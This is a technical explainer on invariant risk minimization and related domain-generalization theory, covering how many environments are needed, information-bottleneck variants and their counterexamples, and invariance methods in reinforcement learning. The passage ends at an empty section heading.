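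$$\sigma_e \tilde\mu > \frac{\|\mu_c\|}{\sigma_c} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2\,\sigma_e\tilde\mu\,\frac{\|\mu_c\|}{\sigma_c} \ge \left|\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right|.$$

The left side of the first condition is the mean of the spurious combination divided by its standard deviation. The right side is the same ratio for the invariant features, so the condition requires the spurious combination to be the clearer signal. The second condition rules out extremely unbalanced labels.

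Suppose the two-mean example also has one invariant feature with mean $y$ and variance 1. The ratios are 2.12 for the spurious projection and 1 for the invariant feature, so the first condition holds. The second holds unless one label makes up more than 98.6% of the examples. The spurious projection alone is 98.3% accurate in training, compared with 84.1% for the invariant feature alone.

IRM's optimum uses both the invariant and the spurious features and reaches 99.0% accuracy. If the spurious means change to (−1, −2), its accuracy drops to 6.8%, because the invariant feature has too little weight to offset the spurious ones. The invariant feature on its own would still give 84.1%.

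Rosenfeld and colleagues estimated how often the first condition holds by simulating environments whose means were drawn at random around a common centre. When the spurious variance was 1, the ratio for the spurious combination was close to $\sqrt{d_e - E}$, so the advantage shrank as the number of environments grew. They compared this with $\sqrt{d_c}$, roughly the value to expect if the invariant means come from a standard normal distribution. By this rule, with 100 spurious and 10 invariant features, the purely spurious predictor would do better in training until there were about 90 environments. With stronger invariant features, it would lose its advantage at a smaller number of environments.

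### Non-linear representations

In the linear model, enough environments remove every misleading solution. Theorem 6.1 shows that the number of environments alone gives no such guarantee when $\Phi$ can be any function. For this result, Rosenfeld and colleagues use the penalised objective instead of the strict constraint and construct a predictor that behaves differently in different regions of the spurious features' space.

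The construction relies on the fact that nearly all samples from a normal distribution in many dimensions lie at about the same distance from the mean. With variance 1, this distance is close to $\sqrt{d_e}$. Rosenfeld and colleagues place a ball of slightly larger radius, $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$ with $\epsilon > 1$, around each training mean $\mu_e$ and around its opposite $-\mu_e$, to cover both labels. Inside the balls, the representation outputs only the invariant features. Outside them, it outputs all the features, and the classifier on top applies the weights ERM would have learned.

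The share of training inputs that fall outside the balls is at most

$$p_\epsilon = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{8}\, d_e \min\{\epsilon - 1, (\epsilon-1)^2\}\right).$$

With 100 spurious features and $\epsilon = 2$, this is about 4 in a million. A training set of 50,000 examples would probably contain none, and the constructed predictor would then match the best invariant predictor on every training example. Even with unlimited data, the penalty is tiny, because it shrinks with $p_\epsilon^2$. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that in high dimensions the constructed predictor will often have a lower objective value, since it has a slightly lower error on the rare inputs outside the balls.

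At test time, however, inputs can fall outside the balls, where the predictor is the same as ERM's. In the same example, the balls have a radius of 14.1. If a new environment's mean is at least 20 away from the centre of every ball, it lies almost six standard deviations outside each of them, and nearly all the new inputs fall outside the balls. If the correlations have also reversed strongly enough, and the ERM classifier worked reasonably well in each training environment, the predictor is wrong on about 97.5% of inputs or more.

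The theorem requires a new environment that is both reversed and far from all the training environments and their opposites. Reversing one training environment does not cause this failure, because the reversed environment's inputs fall in the balls around $\mu_e$ and $-\mu_e$, where the predictor uses only invariant features.

The proof shows that the objective permits the constructed predictor, which is almost indistinguishable in training from the truly invariant one. Neither IRM nor any other method that judges a predictor only by its outputs on training data can therefore reliably choose between them. The theorem does not show which of the two a network would learn. To compute the constructed function, a network would have to recover the hidden features, recognise the clusters that belong to the training environments and change its rule at their edges. Rosenfeld and colleagues do not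 show that gradient descent finds anything like this. There is also no guarantee that a trained network extends the invariant rule to regions without data. In the talk, they suggested limiting the complexity of $\Phi$ as a possible solution, but left the question open.

They also argue that if the training environments do cover the space of possible environments, ERM should generalise just as well, so IRM offers no fundamental improvement. This is plausible for features with a continuous range of values, where a new environment can lie far from everything seen in training. It fits Coloured MNIST less well, because colour has only two values there and both occur in training with every digit, so a test image never falls into an unexplored region. The colour flip rate at test is still far outside the training range. Coloured MNIST therefore lies between full coverage and no coverage, and IRM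 coped with the change in flip rate much better than ERM.

### Linear general position

The original IRM paper gives its own count of the environments needed for linear regression. Arjovsky and colleagues consider inputs with $d$ dimensions and a representation of rank $r$, which keeps $r$ independent combinations of the inputs and discards the other $d - r$. They assume that the label is a linear function of hidden invariant variables plus noise $\varepsilon^e$, and that the inputs mix these variables with spurious ones.

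The training environments are in *linear general position* of degree $r$ if there are more than $d - r + d/r$ of them and, for every non-zero vector $u$, the vectors

$$\mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}]\,u - \mathbb{E}[X^e \varepsilon^e],$$

one for each environment, span more than $d - r$ dimensions.

The vector $u$ can be read as the difference between a candidate predictor's weights and the correct invariant ones. Each vector in the condition is then the gradient of the candidate's squared error in one environment, up to a constant factor. A predictor that meets IRM's constraint cannot improve in any training environment by reweighting the features that $\Phi$ keeps, so all of its gradients must lie in the $d - r$ dimensions that $\Phi$ discards. In linear general position, the gradients of any wrong candidate span more than $d - r$ dimensions. Only the correct weights can therefore meet the constraint,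 so a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.

Suppose there are 90 spurious and 10 invariant features, and the representation keeps exactly the invariant ones. The formula $d - r + d/r$ then gives 100 environments, compared with 91 in Theorem 5.1. The formula is for regression and the theorem is for binary classification, but both counts grow in proportion to the number of spurious features.

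Rosenfeld and colleagues object to the earlier count for three reasons. It depends on the dimension of the raw input, which for images can be far larger than the number of underlying features. It also depends on the rank of $\Phi$, and the theory does not determine the rank of the IRM solution. For a 100-dimensional input, the count is 52 environments at rank 50 but 199 at rank 1. Finally, the count is only an upper bound, so it does not establish what happens with fewer environments.

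Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic, because two environments were often enough in their experiments. For the synthetic regressions in the previous section, the formula gives 12 environments. They used three, and IRM still estimated the weights more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction in every setting. They suggest that in such problems the expected label given the features cannot match across even two environments unless $\Phi$ has extracted the causes. The two-mean example shows this is not true in general. Arjovsky and colleagues also tried to formulate a non-linear version of general position but could not prove one.

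### Fewer environments under stronger assumptions

The two-mean example is hard partly because the variances are equal. Suppose the spurious features have variance 1 in the first environment and 1.5 in the second, with the same means as before. IRM still fails, because the projection on $(4,1)/\sqrt{17}$ has a mean of 1.46 in the first environment and 2.18 in the second, and dividing by the variances gives a best weight of 2.91 in both. However, the data now contain information that IRM does not use, since the covariance of the spurious features given the label differs between the environments and that of the invariant features does not. Subtracting one covariance matrix from the other leaves zero in every invariant direction and 0.5 in every spurious direction.

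*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) turns this idea into an algorithm called ISR-Cov. It finds the directions with zero eigenvalues, those whose variance has not changed, and trains a classifier on those alone. Two environments are enough if their covariances differ suitably. An extended version, *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023), adds algorithms for several classes and for regression. More classes help because each environment supplies a mean for every class, which gives more equations.

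*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) assumes instead that each environment's spurious covariance can be anything, even a choice designed to mislead, as long as it includes an added random component that is independent of the other environments. The algorithm divides the environments into small groups. In the first group, it finds the largest set of feature combinations whose second moments, given the label, are the same across that group's environments. It discards everything else and repeats this with a new group until the number of remaining dimensions equals the number of invariant features, which the user must supply in advance.

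A spurious combination may match within one group by chance, but it is unlikely to match again in the next. With high probability, each round removes at least about half of the remaining spurious dimensions, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of $d_e$. Separate groups are important for the proof because they prevent one combination from being fitted to all the environments at once.

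Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues also proved that IRM still fails with the extra randomness. When $E \le d_e$ and the means are linearly independent, some combination of spurious features still satisfies IRM's constraint. ERM fails too, because under the same limit on environments, any linear classifier whose training accuracy exceeds a certain threshold in every environment has at least 50% error in every environment where the spurious means reverse. That threshold is often only slightly above 50%.

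The table compares the counts, using 90 spurious and 10 invariant features as an example.

| Method | Main assumption | Environments | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM, regression | Linear general position, rank $r$ | $d - r + d/r$ | 100 |
| IRM, two classes | Gaussian features, no coincidences | $d_e + 1$ | 91 |
| ISR, $k$ classes | Class means vary enough | $d_e/k + 1$ | 10 with ten classes |
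| Iterative feature matching | Randomly varying covariances | Order of $\log d_e$ | Depends on constants |
| ISR-Cov | Covariances differ between two environments | 2 | 2 |

The methods that need the fewest environments depend most on the model being right. They assume that invariant features have the same distribution given the label in every environment, which is a stronger requirement than IRM's. If an animal's apparent size varied more in one country's photographs than in another's, a covariance test could discard size as spurious even if size predicted the species equally well in both. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues mention that a constant number of environments would also suffice in their model, but they describe the algorithm that achieves this as extremely brittle.

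The experiments support the general approach, within limits. On synthetic data with 3 invariant and 32 spurious features, and between 3 and 15 environments, iterative matching had the highest test accuracy. The second task used images of digits with an added row of noise whose covariance depended on the environment. The feature-extraction stage does not work there without labels, so the experiment used a related method that matches features during ordinary training. Matching at several layers of the network worked better than matching at the last layer only, provided that the layers became narrower.

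None of these methods solves the original two-mean example. Its covariances are equal, and the projection on $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ has the same distribution in both environments, so this projection passes every matching test.

### Environments drawn at random

A separate line of work assumes that environments, which it usually calls domains, are random draws from a larger population. The goal is then usually to do well on average or in most new domains, with less focus on the worst case.

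In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) assume that some classifier in a given class has an error below a threshold, say 30%, in every domain. They make no other assumption about how the domains are related. Their learner picks the classifier whose highest error over the training domains is lowest. ERM can fail to find such a classifier. Given one classifier with 30% error in every domain and another with 0% error in half the domains and 50% in the rest, ERM picks the second because its average error is only 25%.

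The number of domains needed depends on a quantity that Dwork and colleagues call the *domain shattering dimension*. It is the size of the largest set of domains such that, however one divides the set into two groups, some classifier in the class does well on the first group and badly on the second. "Well" means an error below $\tau - \alpha$ and "badly" an error above $\tau$, for a threshold $\tau$ and a margin $\alpha$. If this dimension is $D$ and the learner has $n$ training domains, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the share of new domains in which its error exceeds $\tau$ is at most of the order of

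$$\frac{D \log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

A lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better in general, although the bound applies to a slightly stricter threshold and sometimes requires adding a few domains to the population.

Dwork and colleagues also proved that $D$ is at most of the order of $V \log(1/\alpha)$, where $V$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with a constant term, $V$ is the number of features plus one. In the worst case, the number of domains therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, as it does for IRM. This number can be much smaller if the domains are similar.

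This guarantee allows failure in rare domains. If a spurious correlation reverses in 1% of domains, there is about an 82% chance that 20 random training domains include no reversal. A classifier that relies on the correlation can then do well in all of the training domains and in 99% of new ones, which meets a target of 95% but would still fail IRM's worst-case test. The bound also does not cover reversed domains outside the population, such as a new country where the model is later deployed.

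Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, bound the average error over domains. They require every domain to be close to a common reference distribution and assume covariate shift, meaning that the relation between the representation and the label is the same in all domains. This assumption excludes the central problem of IRM. In Coloured MNIST, for example, the probability of each label given both shape and colour changes between environments. Wang and colleagues point out that an earlier bound does not clearly separate the effect of more domains from that of more samples. One of its terms shrinks equally whether the number of domains or the number of samples in each domain doubles. Their bound adds a term for generalisation across domains, which depends on the geometry of the space of distributions.

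*How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) reports that the number of samples needed per domain falls as the number of domains grows, down to a fixed minimum. The proof has a serious gap because it assumes that a single classifier fitted to all the domains has an average training error no higher than that of separate classifiers fitted to each one, when its error is at least as high. The bound fails for two domains with the same inputs and opposite labels, where any single classifier averages 50% error however many samples there are.

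Zheng also cites an earlier result that a few training domains can suffice if they differ enough. Here, the direction of the differences matters as well as their size. Training environments with means (10, −7) and (−7, 10) are much further apart than those with means (1, 2) and (2, 1), but the projection on $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ still has the same mean, 2.12, in both environments.

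## Theory: classification tasks where many predictors are invariant

In the linear Gaussian model, IRM needs one more environment than there are spurious features. Some classification tasks have no such threshold. Whether a task has one depends on how informative the invariant features are about the label.

### Fully and partially informative features

Ahuja and colleagues call invariant features *fully informative* if, in every environment, the rest of the input adds no information about the label once those features are known. This condition is written $Y \perp X \mid \Phi^*(X)$, where $\Phi^*$ extracts the invariant features. Otherwise, the invariant features are *partially informative*.

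In the original Coloured MNIST, shape is only partially informative about the label. Colour depends on the label after the random flip, so it carries information about the flip that shape does not. If colour depended on the digit instead, shape would be fully informative, even with the same label noise, because nothing in the image would reveal the flip. In earlier experiments, IRM's advantage over ERM disappeared on a version where colour depends on the digit.

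Ahuja and colleagues argue that most human-labelled datasets have fully informative invariant features. Someone who labels a photograph "cow" looks at the animal, not the pasture, so grass predicts the label only because cows tend to stand on it. An exception is a photograph in which the animal is so blurred that the labeller guesses from the background. If they are right, the Gaussian model, whose invariant features are partially informative, does not cover the usual case in image classification.

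### A task with two features

The simplest example has an invariant feature $X_{inv}$, which is a fair coin flip between 0 and 1, and a label that always equals it. The spurious feature $X_{spu}$ agrees with $X_{inv}$ with probability $p^e$, which is above one half and differs between environments. A linear classifier outputs 1 if

$$w_{inv}\left(x_{inv} - \tfrac12\right) + w_{spu}\left(x_{spu} - \tfrac12\right) \ge 0.$$

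Only four inputs are possible:

| $x_{inv}$ | $x_{spu}$ | Label | Share of examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $p^e/2$ | $(w_{inv} + w_{spu})/2$ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | $(1-p^e)/2$ | $(w_{inv} - w_{spu})/2$ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | $(1-p^e)/2$ | $-(w_{inv} - w_{spu})/2$ |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $p^e/2$ | $-(w_{inv} + w_{spu})/2$ |

Every classifier with $w_{inv} > |w_{spu}|$, such as (1, 0), (1, 0.5) or (1, −0.9), gets all four right. Each has zero error, the minimum possible, so it is optimal in every environment and satisfies IRM's constraint with a representation that keeps both features.

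A new environment changes only the shares in the fourth column, so even infinitely many environments leave the same set of classifiers, although the spurious correlation varies. $X_{spu}$ alone violates the constraint because its reliability differs between environments, but the pair of features satisfies it because $X_{spu}$ adds no information about the label once $X_{inv}$ is known.

The IRMv1 penalty does not help either, because it is a squared gradient, and with cross-entropy that gradient shrinks along with the loss. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 99.3% on every training example (log-odds of 5), the penalty in each environment is about 0.001. At log-odds of 10 it is about 0.0000002. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) has a related theorem for training environments that are very similar. If a representation built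 on spurious features reaches a low enough training loss, it can satisfy a slightly relaxed version of IRMv1's constraint.

As long as the spurious feature takes only the values 0 and 1, no classifier in the set makes mistakes, even if the correlation reverses completely at test. Classifiers that use the feature can fail when it takes other values. For the weights (1, 0.5) and an input with $x_{inv} = 1$ and $x_{spu} = -2$, the score is 0.5 − 1.25 = −0.75, so the classifier outputs 0 when the label is 1. In photographs, this would correspond to a background more extreme than any in the training set.

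### Does ordinary training find the right classifier?

The example is based on one that Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) used in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* to study why ERM relies on spurious features in tasks that look easy. Among the classifiers with zero error, the one with the largest margin (the distance between its boundary and the nearest training point) has $w_{spu} = 0$, because any weight on the spurious feature, positive or negative, brings two of the four points closer to the boundary. Gradient descent on the usual classification losses tends towards the largest-margin classifier when the classes are separable, so it should eventually discard the spurious feature.

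Plain ERM shrinks the spurious feature's relative weight very slowly. Ahuja and colleagues calculated how the ratio $|w_{spu}/w_{inv}|$ falls during training when the features agree 90% of the time. By the time ERM with a penalty on output variance had reduced the ratio to 0.001, the ratio for plain ERM was still at least 0.09.

On richer data, the largest-margin classifier itself depends on the spurious feature. Nagarajan and colleagues trained it on a high-dimensional random transformation of MNIST digits, whose classes a linear classifier could separate perfectly, plus a single colour feature with two values. They increased the training correlation between colour and label in steps from none to perfect, and tested with the correlation reversed. Test accuracy fell steadily as the training correlation increased. Colour took the same two values at test as in training, but the digit images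 were new, so perfect accuracy on the training images did not guarantee correct predictions on the test images.

Ahuja and colleagues also note that the largest margin offers no guarantee in general if the labels are noisy or the input mixes the features. The four-point example therefore makes the problem look easier than it is.

### An impossibility theorem

The general version of the task has several features of each kind:

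$$Y = \mathbb{1}\left[w^*_{inv} \cdot Z_{inv} \ge 0\right] \oplus N, \qquad X = S(Z_{inv}, Z_{spu}).$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The noise $N$ flips the label with probability $q < \tfrac12$, independently of all the features, and $S$ is an invertible linear map that mixes the features into the input. The best achievable error is $q$ in every environment.

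Ahuja and colleagues proved that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee this error in every environment when the training data have bounded invariant features and a gap between the two classes. The proof relies on the fact that the training data do not determine the rule that produced the labels, and it does not involve spurious features.

Suppose there are two invariant features and, without noise, the label is 1 whenever $z_1 \ge 0$. Every training point has $z_1$ at least 1 or at most −1, and lies within distance 2 of the origin. The tilted rule $z_1 + 0.25\, z_2 \ge 0$ then gives every training point the same label as the true rule, since the added term is at most 0.5 in absolute value. The two rules disagree at the point (0.2, −2). An algorithm that had chosen the tilted rule would have an error of $1 - q$ in an environment concentrated on such points.

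The same construction works whenever there is a gap between the training points and the decision boundary. If every training point has a score of at least $c$ in absolute value and lies within a distance $z_{max}$ of the origin, adding a vector of length up to $c/(2 z_{max})$ to the weights changes no training label. Infinitely many rules could therefore have produced the same data. An algorithm returns only one classifier, so it can be right for at most one of those rules.

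Restricting the test environments solves this problem. *Support overlap* for the invariant features means that every value they take at test also occurs in some training environment, though their frequencies can change. No test point then falls in the gap where the candidate rules disagree, so any rule that fits the training data also works at test.

Deng and Jia (2022) point out in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that this assumption is stronger than necessary. If an environment doubled every invariant feature in the example above, many points would lie outside the training region, but every candidate rule would still label them correctly. Deng and Jia replace support overlap with the condition that any classifier on the invariant features that is optimal in training is also optimal at test.

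### Support overlap for the spurious features

If the invariant features overlap, the results for ERM and IRM depend on the spurious features. Ahuja and colleagues consider two cases, again assuming bounded features and a gap between the classes in training.

If every *combination* of invariant and spurious values at test also occurs in training, ERM and IRM both succeed. Some of their solutions use spurious features, but these have no extra error at test because they have none on the training combinations. If the spurious features can take arbitrary new values, both methods fail. Their solutions include classifiers with a small weight on a spurious feature, and a sufficiently extreme value of that feature outweighs the rest of the input. The proof shows that these harmful solutions exist, but not that training would produce one.

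An intermediate case also matters for constant correlations. If every cow in training stands on grass and every camel on sand, both backgrounds occur, but a cow on sand does not. In the two-feature example, this corresponds to $p^e = 1$ in every environment. The weights (0, 1), which ignore the invariant feature, then also give zero training error and satisfy IRM's constraint, but they are wrong on every test example in which the two features disagree.

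### Why linear regression is different

Linear regression does not need support overlap. Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee holds for any feature values at test, provided there are enough training environments in linear general position.

The difference arises because a regression label gives more information than a classification label. A classification label shows only which side of the boundary an example is on, so a slightly wrong weight may leave every predicted class unchanged. In regression, a wrong weight changes the predicted value, and even a small change affects the squared error. Suppose the two features are again in 90% agreement, but are now coded as −1 and 1, and the numerical target equals the invariant feature. A weight of 0.5 on the spurious feature then adds at least 0.09 to the mean squared error, whatever the weight on the invariant feature. ERM alone would therefore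 set the spurious weight to zero.

In regression, if the invariant features are only partially informative, ERM uses the spurious ones, and IRM needs several environments to exclude them. But once the environments determine the correct weights, the resulting linear function also holds far outside the training range. Ahuja and colleagues show that training data from a bounded region can satisfy linear general position, because the condition depends only on averages such as variances and covariances.

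### How the information bottleneck chooses

In the classification examples, many predictors satisfy IRM's constraint, some of which depend only on invariant features. Ahuja and colleagues propose choosing among these predictors with the *information bottleneck*, a principle that favours representations keeping as little information about the input as the task allows. They measure this information by *entropy*, roughly the average number of bits needed to record the representation's value.

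In the two-feature example with 90% agreement, the options are as follows:

| Representation | Entropy | Lowest training error |
|---|---|---|
| $X_{inv}$ only | 1 bit | 0 |
| $X_{spu}$ only | 1 bit | 10% |
| Both | 1.47 bits | 0 |

Among the representations that allow zero error, $X_{inv}$ alone has the lowest entropy, so the bottleneck selects it even without IRM's constraint. This works only because the spurious feature is sometimes wrong in training. If it were always right, all three rows would show 1 bit and zero error, and there would be no basis for choosing between them.

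The bottleneck alone can also select a spurious feature. Suppose that the label is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins shows heads, with 25% of labels flipped, and that a spurious feature matches the final label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another. The two coins have 2 bits of entropy and allow 75% accuracy. The spurious feature has only 1 bit and predicts better, so the bottleneck selects it. IRM's constraint excludes it because how often it matches the label differs between environments.

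Some tasks need both principles. If one spurious feature is a noisy copy of the invariant feature and another is a noisy copy of the final label with varying reliability, IRM's constraint removes the copy of the label and the bottleneck removes the copy of the invariant feature. The combined method, IB-IRM, solves

$$\min_{w,\Phi}\ \bar h(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad \bar R(w \circ \Phi) \le r^{th} \ \text{ and } w \text{ is optimal in every training environment},$$

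where $\bar h$ is the entropy of the output and $\bar R$ the risk, each averaged over the training environments, and $r^{th}$ is the highest acceptable average risk. Dropping the optimality condition gives IB-ERM.

### When the bottleneck provably works

For fully informative features, the guarantee requires support overlap for the invariant features, a gap between the classes, and spurious features of the form

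$$Z_{spu} = A Z_{inv} + W,$$

where $A$ is a matrix and $W$ is bounded noise with mean zero, independent of the invariant features. Each spurious feature is then a combination of the invariant ones plus noise. With $r^{th} = q$, every solution of IB-IRM or IB-ERM ignores the spurious features and reaches the best possible error in all environments.

To see why, consider a linear predictor that gives the features weights $\Phi_{inv}$ and $\Phi_{spu}$. Its output is

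$$(\Phi_{inv} + \Phi_{spu} A)\, Z_{inv} + \Phi_{spu} W.$$

If this predictor reaches the error $q$, its sign must be right for every value of the noise, including values that push the output towards the wrong side. Removing the noise term therefore leaves every training prediction unchanged. It also lowers the entropy, because the sum of two independent, bounded, non-constant quantities has more entropy than either one. A predictor with a non-zero weight on the spurious features therefore cannot be optimal.

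The table shows which methods have a guarantee. Its entries for partially informative features apply when the environments differ enough for IRM's constraint to exclude the spurious features that carry extra information about the label.

| Task | Invariant features | Test values already seen in training | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Fully informative | Not the invariant ones | No | No | No | No |
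| Classification | Fully informative | All combinations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Classification | Fully informative | Invariant only | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Classification | Partially informative | Invariant only | No | No | No | Yes |
| Regression | Fully informative | None needed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regression | Partially informative | None needed | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Ahuja and colleagues recommend IB-IRM when it is unclear which kind of features a dataset has, because it is the only method with a guarantee in every solvable row. Their experiments broadly follow this pattern, and the bottleneck helps mainly when the invariant features are fully informative. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) also reports results in favour of the bottleneck and explains them by the same mechanism.

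Penalising large weights is no substitute for minimising entropy, because the input mixes the features, so a predictor that uses few hidden features may still need large weights on many inputs. Entropy is hard to minimise directly, so the practical version of the method penalises the variance of the output or of a hidden layer. For a given variance, a normal distribution has the highest entropy, so reducing the variance lowers an upper limit on the entropy. The entropy itself may not fall, and the proof does not cover replacing entropy with variance.

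### When the spurious feature is simpler

The guarantee depends on the spurious features being noisy versions of the invariant ones. Deng and Jia examined two other ways the correlation could arise and found that IB-IRM can fail in both.

In their second counterexample, the spurious feature depends on the label. The invariant feature takes the values −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4 with equal probability in every environment, and the label is 1 when it is positive. The spurious feature has one value for each label:

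| Environment | Value when the label is 1 | Value when the label is 0 | Error of the rule "1 if positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Second training | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Test | −1 | 1 | 100% |

Both features predict the label perfectly in training, and for each feature, the same classifier is optimal in both environments. The invariant feature has six equally likely values, so its entropy is 2.58 bits, while the spurious feature has two values and an entropy of 1 bit. The bottleneck therefore selects the spurious feature, and the error rises from 0 to 100% when that feature's sign flips at test. The invariant feature satisfies support overlap here, and the spurious feature's test values, 1 and −1, also occur in training, so only their combinations with the invariant feature are new.

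The entropy gap arises partly because the representation is linear. A non-linear representation could reduce the invariant feature to its sign, which also has 1 bit of entropy. The bottleneck would then no longer favour the wrong feature, but it still would not favour the invariant one.

In their other counterexample, the invariant feature equals the spurious feature plus noise, instead of the other way round. The spurious feature is always −2 in one training environment and always 2 in the other, and the noise is −1 or 1. The sign of the spurious feature again predicts the label perfectly, and the spurious feature has less entropy than the invariant one. At test time, the spurious feature is always 1 and the noise is −2 or 2, so a classifier based on the spurious feature is wrong half the time. The example is rather artificial, since each training environment contains only one label.

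Deng and Jia's Theorem 2 states the general condition for failure. Suppose a linear boundary on the spurious features separates the two labels across all training environments, and these features have lower entropy than the invariant ones in each environment. Then ERM, IRM, IB-ERM and IB-IRM all fail, even with support overlap for the invariant features. For ERM and IRM, the spurious classifier is only one of the optimal solutions, so training might still find a better one, but the objective of the bottleneck methods favours the spurious classifier.

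Perfect separation becomes easier as the number of spurious features grows. Deng and Jia drew as many random points as there were dimensions, between 100 and 10,000, and labelled them at random. A linear classifier separated the labels in all 100 runs for every dimension they tried. If each environment has one spurious value per label, as in the table, $n$ environments supply $2n$ points. With 100 spurious features and fewer than 50 environments, the labels would usually be separable. Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem also concerns having too few environments for the number of spurious features. Real backgrounds vary between photographs within an environment, which makes perfect separation harder than this count suggests.

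A preference for simple representations thus helps only if the true feature is simpler than the spurious one. This is the case when the spurious feature is a noisy copy of the invariant feature, but there is little reason to expect it in photographs, where "mostly green" is a much simpler property than the shape of a cow. *Tackling Distribution Shifts in Task-Oriented Communication with Information Bottleneck* (2024) makes this point about Coloured MNIST, where colour has less entropy than digit shape. It adds a penalty on any information that the environment gives about the label once the representation is known. This penalty is a form of the invariance principle and works only if the relation between colour and label changes between training environments.

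This penalty is zero for colour in the variant of Coloured MNIST where colour matches the label in 90% of images in both training environments. With the acceptable error set at 10%, colour alone meets both of IB-IRM's conditions and needs 1 bit, so the bottleneck removes the digit from the representation. IRM without the bottleneck would keep both features, but would still predict from colour whenever the two disagreed.

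## Invariance methods in reinforcement learning and imitation

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the results of its own actions. At each step it observes all or part of the *state* of its surroundings and chooses an action, which leads to a new state and sometimes to a reward. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to increase the *return*, the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. In imitation learning, the agent learns to copy an expert's recorded actions instead of learning from rewards.

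A policy can depend on spurious features just as a classifier can, so several groups have adapted IRM and invariant causal prediction to reinforcement learning and imitation learning. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats this work as part of causal reinforcement learning, which uses causal relations between variables to help agents in unfamiliar conditions. The methods differ in what they require to stay the same across environments. A *level* is a single instance of the task within an environment.

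### A corridor with a coin

Suppose an agent moves left or right along a corridor of ten cells. It starts in the third cell and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches a coin within seven steps. In every training level the coin is in the tenth cell, at the right-hand end. The walls are blue in one training environment and red in the other.

The intended goal is the coin, but the right-hand end is a *proxy goal*, meaning that pursuing it earns the same reward as pursuing the coin in training and a different one elsewhere. "Go right" and "go to the coin" produce the same states, actions and rewards in every training level. Each policy has a return of 1 in both environments, so neither the average return nor its variance between environments distinguishes them. The gradient in IRMv1 does not distinguish them either, because it depends only on the model's outputs on the training data.

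If the coin is in the first cell, "go to the coin" earns 1 and "go right" earns 0. A level in which the two goals earn different rewards is a *distinguishing level*, and the training data contain none. Changing the wall colour does not separate the goals, because the coin is at the right-hand end whatever the colour. An information bottleneck would, if anything, favour the proxy, since an agent that always goes right does not need to see the coin.

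### Predicting rewards and next states

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) looks for a representation that predicts rewards and next states in the same way in every environment. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a task in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. In a *block MDP* the state is hidden, but each observation can come from only one state. The environments share hidden states, dynamics and rewards, but differ in how the states look to the agent, as when someone moves a robot's camera or changes the lighting.

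Two observations can share a representation if, for every action, they have the same expected reward and lead to the same distribution of next representations. When the observation is a list of separate variables, Zhang and colleagues proved that it is enough to keep the variables that cause the reward, the variables that cause those, and so on. The direct causes alone may not be enough, because the return includes later rewards. In the standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the reward depends on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but predicting the return also requires their velocities.

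For linear systems, the method applies invariant causal prediction to the reward, then to each variable that this step returns. For images, it trains an encoder $\phi$ to minimise

$$J_D + \alpha_R J_R - \alpha_C H(C(\phi)).$$

$J_D$ is the error in predicting the next observation, and $J_R$ is the error in predicting the reward. The classifier $C$ learns to identify the environment from the representation, and $H$ is the entropy of its output, which is high when the representation contains no information about the environment. Each environment also has its own encoder for the other information the model needs to reconstruct the image.

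In the corridor, the distance to the coin equals the distance to the right-hand end in every training state. The two distances predict rewards and next states equally well, and neither contains information about the wall colour, so the objective has the same value for both.

Zhang and colleagues prove a related point with a variable that has one fixed value in every training environment. A correct representation stays valid throughout training when this variable is added to it. If the variable varies in a new environment, the same representation no longer leads to the same distribution of next representations. Their guarantee for the linear method excludes such cases by requiring the kinds of intervention that Peters and colleagues describe. This requirement is awkward because interventions on the causes of the reward can change the dynamics that the environments should share. Invariant causal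 prediction would still find the right variables, but a single model would no longer fit every environment.

In the main reinforcement-learning experiment, the agent had to swing up a pole on a cart. Zhang and colleagues added a copy of one state variable, multiplied by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other and by 3 at test. They also added a little noise to the original variable, which gave the agent more reason to rely on the copy. Over ten runs, their method produced a much smaller gap between training and test performance than ordinary training on the pooled data or training with an IRM penalty.

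The comparison with IRM may be a little unfair, because the observations included a label identifying the environment. A representation that keeps this label trivially satisfies IRM's constraint, because no value of the representation occurs in both environments. The entropy term in Zhang and colleagues' objective penalises keeping the label.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained models to predict the movements of a simulated running robot against two background colours, then tested them on two new colours. A version trained on only one background did worse on the new colours. They explain that it is impossible to tell what is causal from a single environment.

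### The optimal policy

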